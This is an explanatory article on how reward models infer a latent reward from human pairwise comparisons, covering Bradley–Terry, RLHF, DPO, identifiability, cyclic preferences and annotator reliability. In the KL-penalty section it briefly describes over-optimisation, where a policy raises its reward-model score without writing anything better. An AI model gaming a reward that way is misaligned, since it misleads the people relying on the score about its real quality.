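# Latent Reward in Human Preference Data: How Reward Models Infer What People Want

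## What is a latent reward, and how is it learned from choices?

A latent reward is an unobserved score assumed to underlie a person's choice between options. Developers train language models partly on such choices. An annotator, a person who compares or rates responses to produce training data, reads a prompt and two responses written by a language model, then picks the better one. The record of that choice is called a pairwise comparison. Developers use many thousands of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to score any response to a prompt, with higher scores for the responses people tend to choose. They then train the language model to write responses that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

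*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. Two models were asked who the South African president is. One answered with only a name, Jacob Zuma. The other, GPT-4, named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and that it is worth checking a recent source. The person comparing the answers chose GPT-4's.

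That choice is one bit of data. The person may have wanted the right name, liked the caution, or assumed the longer answer was better. The bit doesn't record how strong the preference was, or whether the same person would choose the same way tomorrow. A reward model learns what people want only from bits like this one and an assumption about how choices arise.

### Random utility

The assumption comes from psychology. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone set out to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. He started from the fact that a person who compares the same two specimens on different days sometimes gives different answers. So the value a person perceives in a specimen must fluctuate around some typical level. These fluctuations reverse the order of two specimens more often when their typical levels are close together. The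 proportion of times a person picks one specimen over the other therefore measures the distance between their typical levels.

Later writers call this a random utility model. Option A has a value $u_A + \varepsilon_A$, where $u_A$ is fixed and $\varepsilon_A$ varies randomly from one occasion to the next. The person chooses A whenever this value is larger than option B's value, $u_B + \varepsilon_B$. In Thurstone's simplest version, the random parts are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. A companion paper, *Three Psychophysical Laws*, states that the proportions are not proportions of correct judgments, because there is no outside standard of correctness for qualities like these. Preference data today also lacks such a standard, so nothing in a comparison marks it as a mistake.

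Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. In 1959, Duncan Luce derived the same model from the axiom that the relative odds of choosing one option over another should not depend on what other options are available. Yellott (1977) explains in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment* that, for choices between two options, Luce's axiom is equivalent to Thurstone's theory if the difference between the two random parts follows a logistic distribution instead of a normal one. This change makes little difference in practice. Suppose people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, and B over C 75 per cent of the time. The logistic version predicts that they will choose A over C 90 per cent of the time, and the normal version predicts 91 per cent.

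The source of the randomness matters more. Thurstone was describing one observer who wavers. He was willing to extend the method to a group of people who each judge a pair once, but only "if the group is not split in some curious way" by prejudices about the specimens. The economist Daniel McFadden drew on Thurstone and Luce to build the multinomial logit models that economists fit to consumer choices. In Access Magazine, he describes the randomness as a distribution of tastes, so people may each be quite sure of their choice and simply differ from one another. Wavering and disagreement lead to the same kind of formula, so an analyst cannot tell from the formula alone which of them produced the data.

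### The Bradley–Terry formula

Reward modelling uses the logistic version, under Bradley and Terry's name. Write $r(x,y)$ for the latent reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The Bradley–Terry model puts the chance that an annotator chooses A over B at

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Solving for the gap gives

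$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln \frac{P(A \succ B \mid x)}{P(B \succ A \mid x)}.$$

The gap in reward is the logarithm of the odds. If 75 of 100 choices favour A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the estimated gap is $\ln 3$, about 1.10. An even split gives a gap of 0, a 90–10 split gives 2.20, and a 99–1 split gives 4.60.

The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards. Adding 5 to both rewards changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Even unlimited comparisons leave other things about the reward undetermined. The gap is also measured relative to the randomness in the choices. If the annotators became more careful and the split moved from 75–25 to 90–10, the estimated gap would double from 1.10 to 2.20, even though the two responses had not changed.

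### From simulated robots to chatbots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought the formula into modern machine learning. The researchers wanted to train neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games without writing a reward by hand. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. From these choices, one network estimated a reward, which the researchers described as "a latent factor explaining the human's judgments". They compared this reward to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other. A second network learned to maximise the estimated reward. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

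The researchers also modified the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the chance of a mistake approaches zero as the gap in reward grows. Real people keep making mistakes at some constant rate, so the researchers assumed a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random. This caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95 per cent.

Two years later Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to text. They had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, so they asked for the best of four continuations instead. After 5,000 such choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built InstructGPT at OpenAI, using a pipeline that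 became standard. Annotators preferred the output of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### The training pipeline

Ouyang and colleagues first hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, to write demonstrations, which are good answers to prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations. The later steps started from this fine-tuned model, and the researchers kept a fixed copy of it, called the reference model, to measure how the model changed.

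For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator then ranked four to nine responses. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is an efficient way to collect them. The comparisons are far from independent, though, and when the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data. They therefore kept all the comparisons from each prompt together in training.

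The annotators were told to work out what the user who wrote each prompt intended, though Ouyang and colleagues note that the annotators' reading could differ from what the user meant. Two annotators made the same choice about 73 per cent of the time. If all of them shared one latent reward and every pair were equally hard, they would have to split about 84 to 16 on each pair to agree at that rate, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.6. But a group with firm and differing tastes could also agree 73 per cent of the time.

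To build the reward model, developers take a trained language model and replace its last layer. That layer normally turns the network's internal representation of the text, a list of several thousand numbers, into a score for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The new layer, called the scoring head, is linear and outputs a single number. As *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) describes, developers usually read that number at the last token, after the network has processed the whole prompt and response. Liu and colleagues point out that if the rest of the network stayed fixed, fitting the head would be an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two responses being compared. In practice, developers train the whole network.

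Real data almost never include enough judgments of the same pair to give a count like the "75 of 100" in the textbook example. Ziegler and colleagues had five annotators answer the same question for only 5 per cent of their questions, and did that to measure agreement. A reward model therefore has to estimate the odds for a pair from choices that people made about other pairs, which it can do only if its internal representation places similar responses close together. Starting from a language model makes the method workable because it provides such a representation.

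Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which the annotator chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

With the same 75–25 split, a reward model that scores A 1.10 higher than B has a loss of 0.29 on each of the 75 choices for A and 1.39 on each of the 25 choices for B, an average of 0.56. If the gap is 3, the loss is lower on the choices for A but much higher on the choices for B, and the average is 0.80. With no gap, the average is 0.69. The average is lowest when the gap is exactly $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. So with enough data and a network flexible enough to fit it, minimizing the loss moves the predicted probabilities towards the observed proportions, regardless of what produced those proportions.

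The InstructGPT reward models correctly predicted which response an annotator chose 72 per cent of the time for annotators who had contributed to the training data, and 70 per cent of the time for those who had not. Annotators agreed with each other about as often.

In the last stage the language model becomes a policy, a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses that further training can shift. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (in InstructGPT, proximal policy optimisation or PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. The objective has a second term:

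$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that drift is penalised. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in implementations the reward usually arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accumulates token by token. The penalty keeps some variety in the responses and, more importantly, keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained. Further from that text, the scores are unreliable, and a policy can raise its score without writing anything better, which is called over-optimisation.

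### The induced reward and DPO

This objective has an exact solution, which links rewards and policies more tightly than the pipeline suggests. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on it. Define the policy

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to one. It takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

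$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_r\big).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_r$.

Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write A and B, and A's reward is $\ln 3$ higher because annotators chose A three times as often as B. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy also writes A three times as often. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A $3^{10}$, or 59,049, times as often, so B almost never appears even though annotators chose it a quarter of the time. How much of the annotators' uncertainty the finished model reflects depends on $\beta$, which the developer picks, and has little to do with the comparisons.

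Now read the solution backwards. Taking logarithms gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Any policy, however it was trained, is therefore optimal for some reward, called the induced reward. We can compute it, up to a constant for each prompt, from the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to responses. A response has a high induced reward if the policy is more likely to write it than the reference model is.

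The constant is a sum over every possible response and would be hopeless to calculate. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only gaps between responses to the same prompt, and there the constant cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for the ratio $\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. Putting the induced reward into the reward model's loss then gives

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l)\big),$$

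which contains no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, minimises this loss on the comparisons directly. Each step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, by more when the induced reward has the two in the wrong order. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as PPO for controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a conversation. It is much simpler to run. It does not escape the assumption, though: DPO still fits a Bradley–Terry model with one score per response, and only the place where the score is stored has changed.

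### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Much training now uses no human comparisons. For mathematics and code, a program can often check whether an answer is right, and developers reward the policy with a 1 or a 0, so there is no latent reward to infer. DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known product of this approach. Liu and colleagues say the difficulty is that correct answers may be rare, so the policy has to produce them by chance before it can learn from them. They regard checkable rewards as a complement to human feedback, because a checker measures a narrow kind of quality and leaves out tone, style and much of what makes an answer helpful.

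Some methods use an AI judge in place of a human annotator. In Constitutional AI, a method from 2022, a model first criticises and revises its own responses using written principles, and then an AI evaluator chooses between pairs of responses. Developers can fit a reward model to those choices just as they would to a person's, but the latent reward is then the one behind the judge's choices, which may differ from the one behind people's. AI judges are often used with written rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading a response. Because people supply the rubric, they state at least some of their criteria directly, whereas with comparisons all of the criteria have to be inferred.

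Developers still rely on human choices when no answer can be verified as correct. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on post-training, Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. By his account, a typical contract for human preference data costs around $500,000, and the buyer throws away much of the first batches while working out what to ask for. Some data come from users, as when ChatGPT shows them two answers side by side. Human comparisons are also used to rank finished models. Arena, a company that grew out of a public leaderboard where visitors vote between two anonymous answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026. Lambert calls collecting preference data the most opaque part of post-training, and few developers release theirs, so outsiders cannot tell how much human comparisons contribute to the leading models.

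### Three meanings of "latent reward"

Lambert also complains that the field conflates rewards and preferences. The phrase "latent reward" can cause similar confusion because people use it for three different quantities.

A latent reward can mean the score that best predicts annotators' choices. Minimizing the loss produces this score, which summarizes the data. If annotators choose longer answers because they are tired, the score should include length under this definition.

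Latent reward can also mean one person's goal, which is what that person would want with adequate information and reflection. Annotators' choices can differ from this goal. In an early study by Ziegler and colleagues, models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and annotators preferred the results to summaries written by people. The researchers suspected that some annotators looked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy. If so, copying earns a high score even when a reader with more time would have wanted a different summary.

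Latent reward can also mean the average of individual people's latent rewards across a population. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and did not claim that it captured a population average.

The three would coincide if everyone had the same latent reward, if the randomness in their choices were logistic, and if they chose what they would want on reflection. They can differ even if only the first condition fails. Suppose four in five annotators favour A by a gap of 2.71, so that they choose it 15 times out of 16, and the remaining fifth favour B by a gap of 15 and almost never choose A. A then gets 75 per cent of the choices, and a reward model scores it 1.10 higher than B, but the average latent reward is 0.83 higher for B. If the minority's gap were 8, the average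 would be 0.57 higher for A, but the choices would look almost the same, because someone with a gap of 8 picks the other option only about three times in ten thousand.

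## When do comparisons determine the latent reward?

Suppose all the choices come from one stable source, which picks response A over response B with the same probability each time that pair appears. Unlimited comparisons would then give a developer the exact probability for every pair in the data, but nothing else. A property of the latent reward is identifiable if those probabilities determine it. If the property can change while the probabilities stay the same, a larger dataset won't help identify it.

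### Shift and scale

The zero point of the reward is arbitrary for each prompt. A developer can add any number $c(x)$ to the reward of every response to prompt $x$, and a different number for every other prompt, without changing any predictions. So if a reward model gives a poem 4 and a proof 2 for different prompts, the poem isn't necessarily the better answer to its prompt. Liu and colleagues advise either fixing the constant by convention or reading the scores only as rankings within a prompt. The constant is harmless when training a policy, because the best policy for a prompt depends only on the differences between the rewards of its responses.

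The size of the gaps is ambiguous too. Let $k$ stand for how consistently the source picks the response with the higher reward:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(k\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big).$$

Comparisons determine only the product of $k$ and the reward gap, where $k$ is the factor that converts the gap into log-odds. For example, if one response is preferred at odds of 3 to 1, the gap could be 1.10 with $k = 1$, 0.55 with $k = 2$, or 11 with $k = 0.1$. The usual formula sets $k$ to 1.

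If $k$ is the same everywhere, developers can compensate for it when they tune the KL penalty $\beta$, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. This doesn't work if $k$ varies between prompts. Suppose two improvements matter equally to people, but one corrects an obvious error and wins 90 per cent of comparisons, while the other tightens an argument in a long essay and wins 60 per cent because annotators often miss it. The reward model gives the first a gap of 2.20 and the second a gap of 0.41, so the policy learns the first much more strongly.

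### What noise reveals

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out such ambiguities for many kinds of data. They treat a data source as a function that turns a reward into data. Rewards that produce the same data form a group, and even unlimited data can at best identify the group. The ambiguity is harmless if every reward in the group gives the same result in the intended use, such as the same optimal policy.

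Their setting is a sequence of steps, each with its own reward. In a language model, the steps are tokens and a full sequence is a whole response. If a person compares full sequences with Bradley–Terry noise of known strength, unlimited comparisons determine the total reward of each sequence up to one shared constant, but not how that total is divided among the steps. Credit for an early token can therefore move to a later one. All sequences share one constant because people in this setting also compare sequences with different starting points. Annotators compare responses only within a prompt, which leaves one free constant per prompt.

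Perfectly consistent choices are less informative than noisy ones. If a person always picks the response with the higher reward, then rewards of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same choices as rewards of 1, 2 and 300, and the comparisons show only the order. With Bradley–Terry noise, the person sometimes picks the lower-reward response, and how often this happens also shows the size of the gap, as it did for Thurstone's handwriting specimens. This inference depends on the assumed form of the noise. Skalse and colleagues stress that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the gaps in this way, and that real people are unlikely to fit the assumed form exactly.

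The order of the rewards is enough for a policy that always writes the single best response. The KL-penalised objective also requires the sizes of the gaps, because the gap between A and B determines how much more often the policy writes A than B. Choices under uncertainty require them too, since the order A, B, C does not determine whether getting B for certain is better than an even chance of A or C. A developer could ask people to choose between such lotteries. Skalse and colleagues show that these choices would identify the total reward up to shift and scale, even if they contained no noise.

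### When a Bradley–Terry reward exists

So far we have assumed that a Bradley–Terry reward exists, but some preferences don't fit one. With three responses, the reward must match three pairwise preference probabilities using only two independent reward differences.

In the earlier case, people choose A over B 75 per cent of the time, and B over C 75 per cent of the time. Reward gaps add, so the odds multiply, and two sets of 3 to 1 odds give 9 to 1, which means the model must predict A over C at 90 per cent. If the developer never collects comparisons of A and C, the model fits the data perfectly and still predicts 90 per cent for the missing pair, even if people would really choose A 60 per cent of the time. If the developer collects equal numbers of comparisons for all three pairs, and people choose A over C 75 per cent of the time, the best fit is wrong about every pair. It predicts 68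 per cent for A over B and for B over C, and 82 per cent for A over C.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the data and ask when such a reward exists. Each record is a triplet of a prompt, a winner and a loser. For a given prompt, write $w(A,B)$ for the share of records in which A won and B lost. Their conditional preference distribution is

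$$\omega(A \succ B) = \frac{w(A,B)}{w(A,B) + w(B,A)},$$

which is A's share of the wins in all comparisons of A with B. It makes sense whether or not anyone has a latent reward, and it is all the preference information that the comparisons contain.

A Bradley–Terry model can reproduce $\omega$ exactly if and only if some positive function $h$ satisfies

$$\frac{w(A,B)}{w(B,A)} = \frac{h(A)}{h(B)}$$

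for every pair in the data. The left side is the odds of A over B. The condition requires these odds to split into one number for each response, and the reward is then $r = \log h$. With three responses, this means that the odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must multiply to 1. In the example they do if A beats C 90 per cent of the time ($3 \times 3 \times \tfrac19 = 1$), and they don't if A beats C 75 per cent of the time ($3 \times 3 \times \tfrac13 = 3$). Many datasets have only two responses per prompt. There is then a single probability and a single gap for each prompt, so the condition always holds and the data for that prompt cannot expose a misfit.

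One way to guarantee the condition is to draw winners and losers independently. Suppose a developer takes every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one, without asking anybody to judge. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two models' probabilities, the odds of A over B are

$$\frac{p_+(A)}{p_-(A)} \bigg/ \frac{p_+(B)}{p_-(B)},$$

which splits as required, with reward $r(A) = \log\big(p_+(A)/p_-(A)\big)$. If the strong model writes A 60 per cent of the time and the weak model writes it 20 per cent of the time, A's reward is $\ln 3$. The expression has the same form as the induced reward in DPO, with the strong model as the policy and the weak one as the reference. The "latent reward" in such a dataset measures how typical a response is of the strong model, which is only as close to what people want as the two models make it.

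Pukdee and colleagues also prove a converse, that for any $\omega$ that fits Bradley–Terry, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same $\omega$. They suggest using independence as a diagnostic, and warn about datasets in which someone edits a rejected response to make the chosen one, since the winner then depends heavily on the loser. The warning is reasonable, but data can fail a test of independence and still fit Bradley–Terry. If a developer samples two responses from one model and an annotator chooses between them exactly as Bradley–Terry assumes, the winner and loser are generally not independent, because whether a response wins depends on the response it was compared with. The converse implies only that some other dataset with the same $\omega$ has independent winners and losers.

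### The closest Bradley–Terry model

When no Bradley–Terry reward fits, training still returns one. Pukdee and colleagues show which. Their proof groups the records by pair. For each pair, the average loss is the cross-entropy between the observed split and the predicted split, and a cross-entropy is the sum of two parts: the entropy of the observed split, which no reward can change, and the KL divergence from the observed split to the predicted one. So the expected loss is

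$$C + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\omega(A \succ B)\,\big\|\,\sigma(r(A) - r(B))\big)\Big],$$

where $C$ does not depend on the reward and the average weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. In the earlier 75–25 example, the entropy is the loss of 0.56 that remains at the right gap, and the KL divergence is the extra 0.24 at a gap of 3. If a perfect fit exists, minimising the loss finds it, at least for the pairs in the data. Otherwise it finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence.

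Suppose people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two times in three. The odds around the loop multiply to 8, so no reward fits these choices exactly. At the minimum of the loss, the predicted number of wins for each response must equal its observed number. If each pair is compared equally often, every response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. The fit therefore gives all three the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair. Anyone who looked only at the rewards would think people were indifferent between the three, when they have a clear preference within each pair.

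The fitted scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. Suppose the dataset holds ten times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair. The best fit then puts A 0.29 above C, and C 0.29 above B. It predicts that people choose A over C 57 per cent of the time, but they actually choose C two times in three. A policy trained on these scores would favour A because the developer compared A with B more often than the other pairs. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the learned reward depends in general on which policy generated the responses in the dataset. This becomes a practical problem when developers train in rounds, since each new policy changes the mix of pairs.

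Pukdee and colleagues tested the theory on simulated choices. They started with choices that exactly fitted a known reward, scaled from −1 to 1, then added three-way cycles that left each response's total wins unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the model trained on the cyclic data recovered the known reward about as well as the model trained on the original data, with typical errors of 0.07 and 0.10 respectively. But the cyclic model's predicted probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average, compared with 2.8 for the original model. More data kept reducing the error in the reward, but much of the error in the probabilities remained because a single score for each response can't represent a cycle.

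### How much data is enough

Real datasets are finite, so even when a perfect reward exists, how quickly training finds it depends on two properties. Pukdee and colleagues call the first the margin, the size of the true difference in reward between two responses. A reward model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error on that difference is smaller than the margin, so a rough estimate is enough when the margin is large.

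The second is connectivity. Imagine that annotators compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across. Anyone could then add 10 to the rewards of both C and D without contradicting a single choice, and the data would leave open whether C beats A. A neural network shares what it learns between similar responses, so the general definition replaces the missing link with a worst case over all the rewards $f$ and $g$ that the network can represent:

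$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{training pairs}}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_{\text{test responses}}(f - g)},$$

where $\Delta f$ is the gap that $f$ assigns to a pair and the variance is taken within each prompt. If $\lambda$ is close to zero, there are two rewards that nearly agree on the training comparisons and disagree about the responses that matter later. For a simple table of scores, $\lambda$ is zero exactly when the comparisons fall into separate islands, as they do with A–B and C–D.

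Margin and connectivity combine in a guarantee. With high probability, the share of test pairs that the reward model ranks correctly is at least

$$\Pr\big(|\text{true gap}| \ge t\big) - \frac{D \cdot \text{complexity}}{t^2 \lambda}$$

for any threshold $t$, where $D$ is a constant and the complexity term grows with the flexibility of the network and shrinks as comparisons accumulate. A high threshold makes the second term small, but then fewer pairs count towards the first.

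In simulations with 16 items, spacing the true scores evenly without changing their order raised accuracy, mostly when data were scarce and on the closest pairs. The researchers then varied the quality of the losing items. When nearly all the losers were very poor, or nearly all were very good, connectivity fell from a peak of about 4 to 0.03 or less, and accuracy was poor. But high connectivity did not guarantee high accuracy, and choosing losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the gaps between scores were already wide.

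They also tried real preference data. For each of four public datasets, they trained a linear scoring head on a frozen Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using 10,000 comparisons. They then tested all four heads on pairs from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
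| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasise safety, while UltraFeedback covers general instructions, so it makes sense that the first two connect poorly to the test. SHP beats both despite its smaller margin, which fits the theory. But the experiment covers only four datasets, and another reward model, not people, supplied the "correct" answers in the test. The connectivity estimates also look rough, because UltraFeedback scored 0.0009 on its own test set, below SHP, when the experiment's definition says a dataset tested on its own distribution should score 1. The practical advice is to collect comparisons that resemble the choices the reward model will later make, and this doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

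### Models that allow cycles

No amount of data will let a single score represent cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether individuals have such preferences. A group can have them even if none of its members does, and *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes a similar mixture of consistent orderings to explain cycles in language models' choices.

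One remedy is a network that reads both responses together and outputs the probability that the first wins. It can represent any pattern of choices, and with unlimited data its prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other pairs were in the dataset. But comparing every pair among 100 candidate responses requires running the network 4,950 times, while a reward model needs only 100 runs. The probability it assigns to a given response winning also tends to change when the two responses swap places in the input.

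Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, found a cheaper way. Their general preference model reads each response once and gives it a vector instead of a single number. In the simplest version the vector has two entries, $v = (a, b)$, and the log-odds of response 1 over response 2 are

$$s(1 \succ 2) = a_1 b_2 - b_1 a_2.$$

Swapping the responses flips the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If every response has $b = 1$, the formula reduces to $a_1 - a_2$, which is the Bradley–Terry model with $a$ as the reward. If the vectors for A, B and C point in three directions 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With vectors of length 0.89, each wins two times in three, as in the earlier example where Bradley–Terry gave even odds. Vectors with more dimensions can represent any set of pairwise probabilities between 0 and 1. On datasets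 that Zhang and colleagues built to contain cycles, the vector model was nearly always right, while Bradley–Terry did no better than guessing.

It also cannot represent some preferences. In two dimensions, a response beats only those whose vectors lie within the half-turn on one side of its own. The three vectors of a cycle surround the centre, so no fourth response can beat all three, even if people would always choose it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions does not remove this limitation, because for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single response. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward gap to the cyclic term, so it can represent a response that beats all others by giving it a high reward.

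General preference models and hybrids gain little over Bradley–Terry on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark in which a model picks the best of four responses. With Llama-3.1-8B as the base, Bradley–Terry scored 70.10, the better of two general preference models 70.08, and the better hybrid 70.95. With the smaller Gemma-2B, the scores were 55.93, 56.40 and 57.63. These differences are weak evidence about cycles, because the benchmark marks answers as right or wrong, and a model that gives each response a single score could in principle get every question right. Huang and colleagues also found that the cyclic part of their trained model may have picked up some ordinary ranking. The clear wins for these models come from data with manufactured cycles, and we don't yet know how common cycles are in the comparisons that developers collect.

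### Training without a single score

If there is no reward to maximise, a developer needs another target for the policy. Munos and colleagues use a game. Two policies each write a response to the same prompt, a preference model gives the probability that one beats the other, and each policy tries to win. They look for the Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

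$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

In the A–B–C cycle, a policy that always writes A loses two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always writes C. The equilibrium policy writes each response a third of the time.

Munos and colleagues argue that this also makes the result more stable. In their example, the preferences of three types of people combine into a cycle, and one type is slightly rarer than the others. If its share is 30.3 per cent, the equilibrium policy writes the three responses 34.8, 34.8 and 30.3 per cent of the time. A policy that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward writes only one response, and switches to another if the rarer type becomes slightly more common than the others. The contrast is real but overstated, because developers normally add the KL penalty. The reward gap between those two responses is only about 0.06. With $\beta = 0.1$ and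 a reference model that writes them equally often, the trained policy would still write both, one about 1.8 times as often as the other.

Munos and colleagues' version for language models also has a KL penalty, which makes the equilibrium unique. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, improves the policy against a blend of itself and the reference model, and converges without storing earlier policies. On a summarisation task judged by a large language model, the best variant beat a conventional RLHF policy 60 per cent of the time. They say this isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because one used a preference model and the other a reward model, and the quality of those models could explain the difference.

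The penalised equilibrium has a form that is easy to compare with ordinary RLHF. Since it must be the best reply to itself, it satisfies

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{P(y \,\succ\, \pi^* \mid x)/\beta}.$$

This is the solution from the standard objective, with the reward replaced by the probability that $y$ beats the policy's own responses. The equilibrium policy therefore still has an induced reward, but each response's reward depends on the opponent it is compared against. These rewards change when the policy changes, so a developer cannot compute them once and reuse them to filter data, compare training runs or pick the best of 100 drafts.

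With a true cycle, there may be no best draft. No other policy beats one that writes A, B and C equally often on average, but each user sees only one answer, and two people in three would prefer one of the others to it.

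## Is there a stable preference behind each answer?

The identification results apply to a source that picks response A over response B with the same probability every time the pair appears. Annotators may not behave this way. An annotator with no view about two responses still has to click on one, and the dataset records that click like any other.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) that developers have worked hard on combining annotators' answers but have done almost nothing to check whether those answers express preferences. They draw on sixty years of survey research and psychology.

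In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse compared the answers the same people gave to the same political questions at different times, and found that the correlation was low on several issues. Many people apparently had no opinion and answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. When a survey offers "I don't know", the distribution of answers can change a lot.

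The psychologist Paul Slovic described a different problem in 1995. People may care about a question but have no ready answer to it, so they construct one from whatever considerations come to mind. How the question is asked then affects the answer. People sometimes choose gamble A over gamble B but put a higher price on B, and they react differently to the same treatment when told its survival rate is 90 per cent than when told its mortality rate is 10 per cent. Thurstone also described perceived value as fluctuating, but around a fixed centre, whereas here the wording of the question can move the centre.

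Annotators can also understand the question differently. If the instructions ask for the more "helpful" response, one annotator may look for information, another for emotional support and another for steps to act on. Each may be consistent. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found the same kind of difference in short written answers from the 1,500 participants in PRISM about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of participants. But among those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the model to voice unpopular views.

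### Four types of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types, with a test and a remedy for each.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion; the annotator answers because the task requires it | Ask the same question again later | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgement formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask the same thing in different words | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
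| Measurement artefact | A fault in the process, such as confusion or inattention | Swap the order of the options; look for illogical ratings | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude or taste, perhaps still unsettled | Check that the answer survives the other tests | Train on it, and represent disagreement between people |

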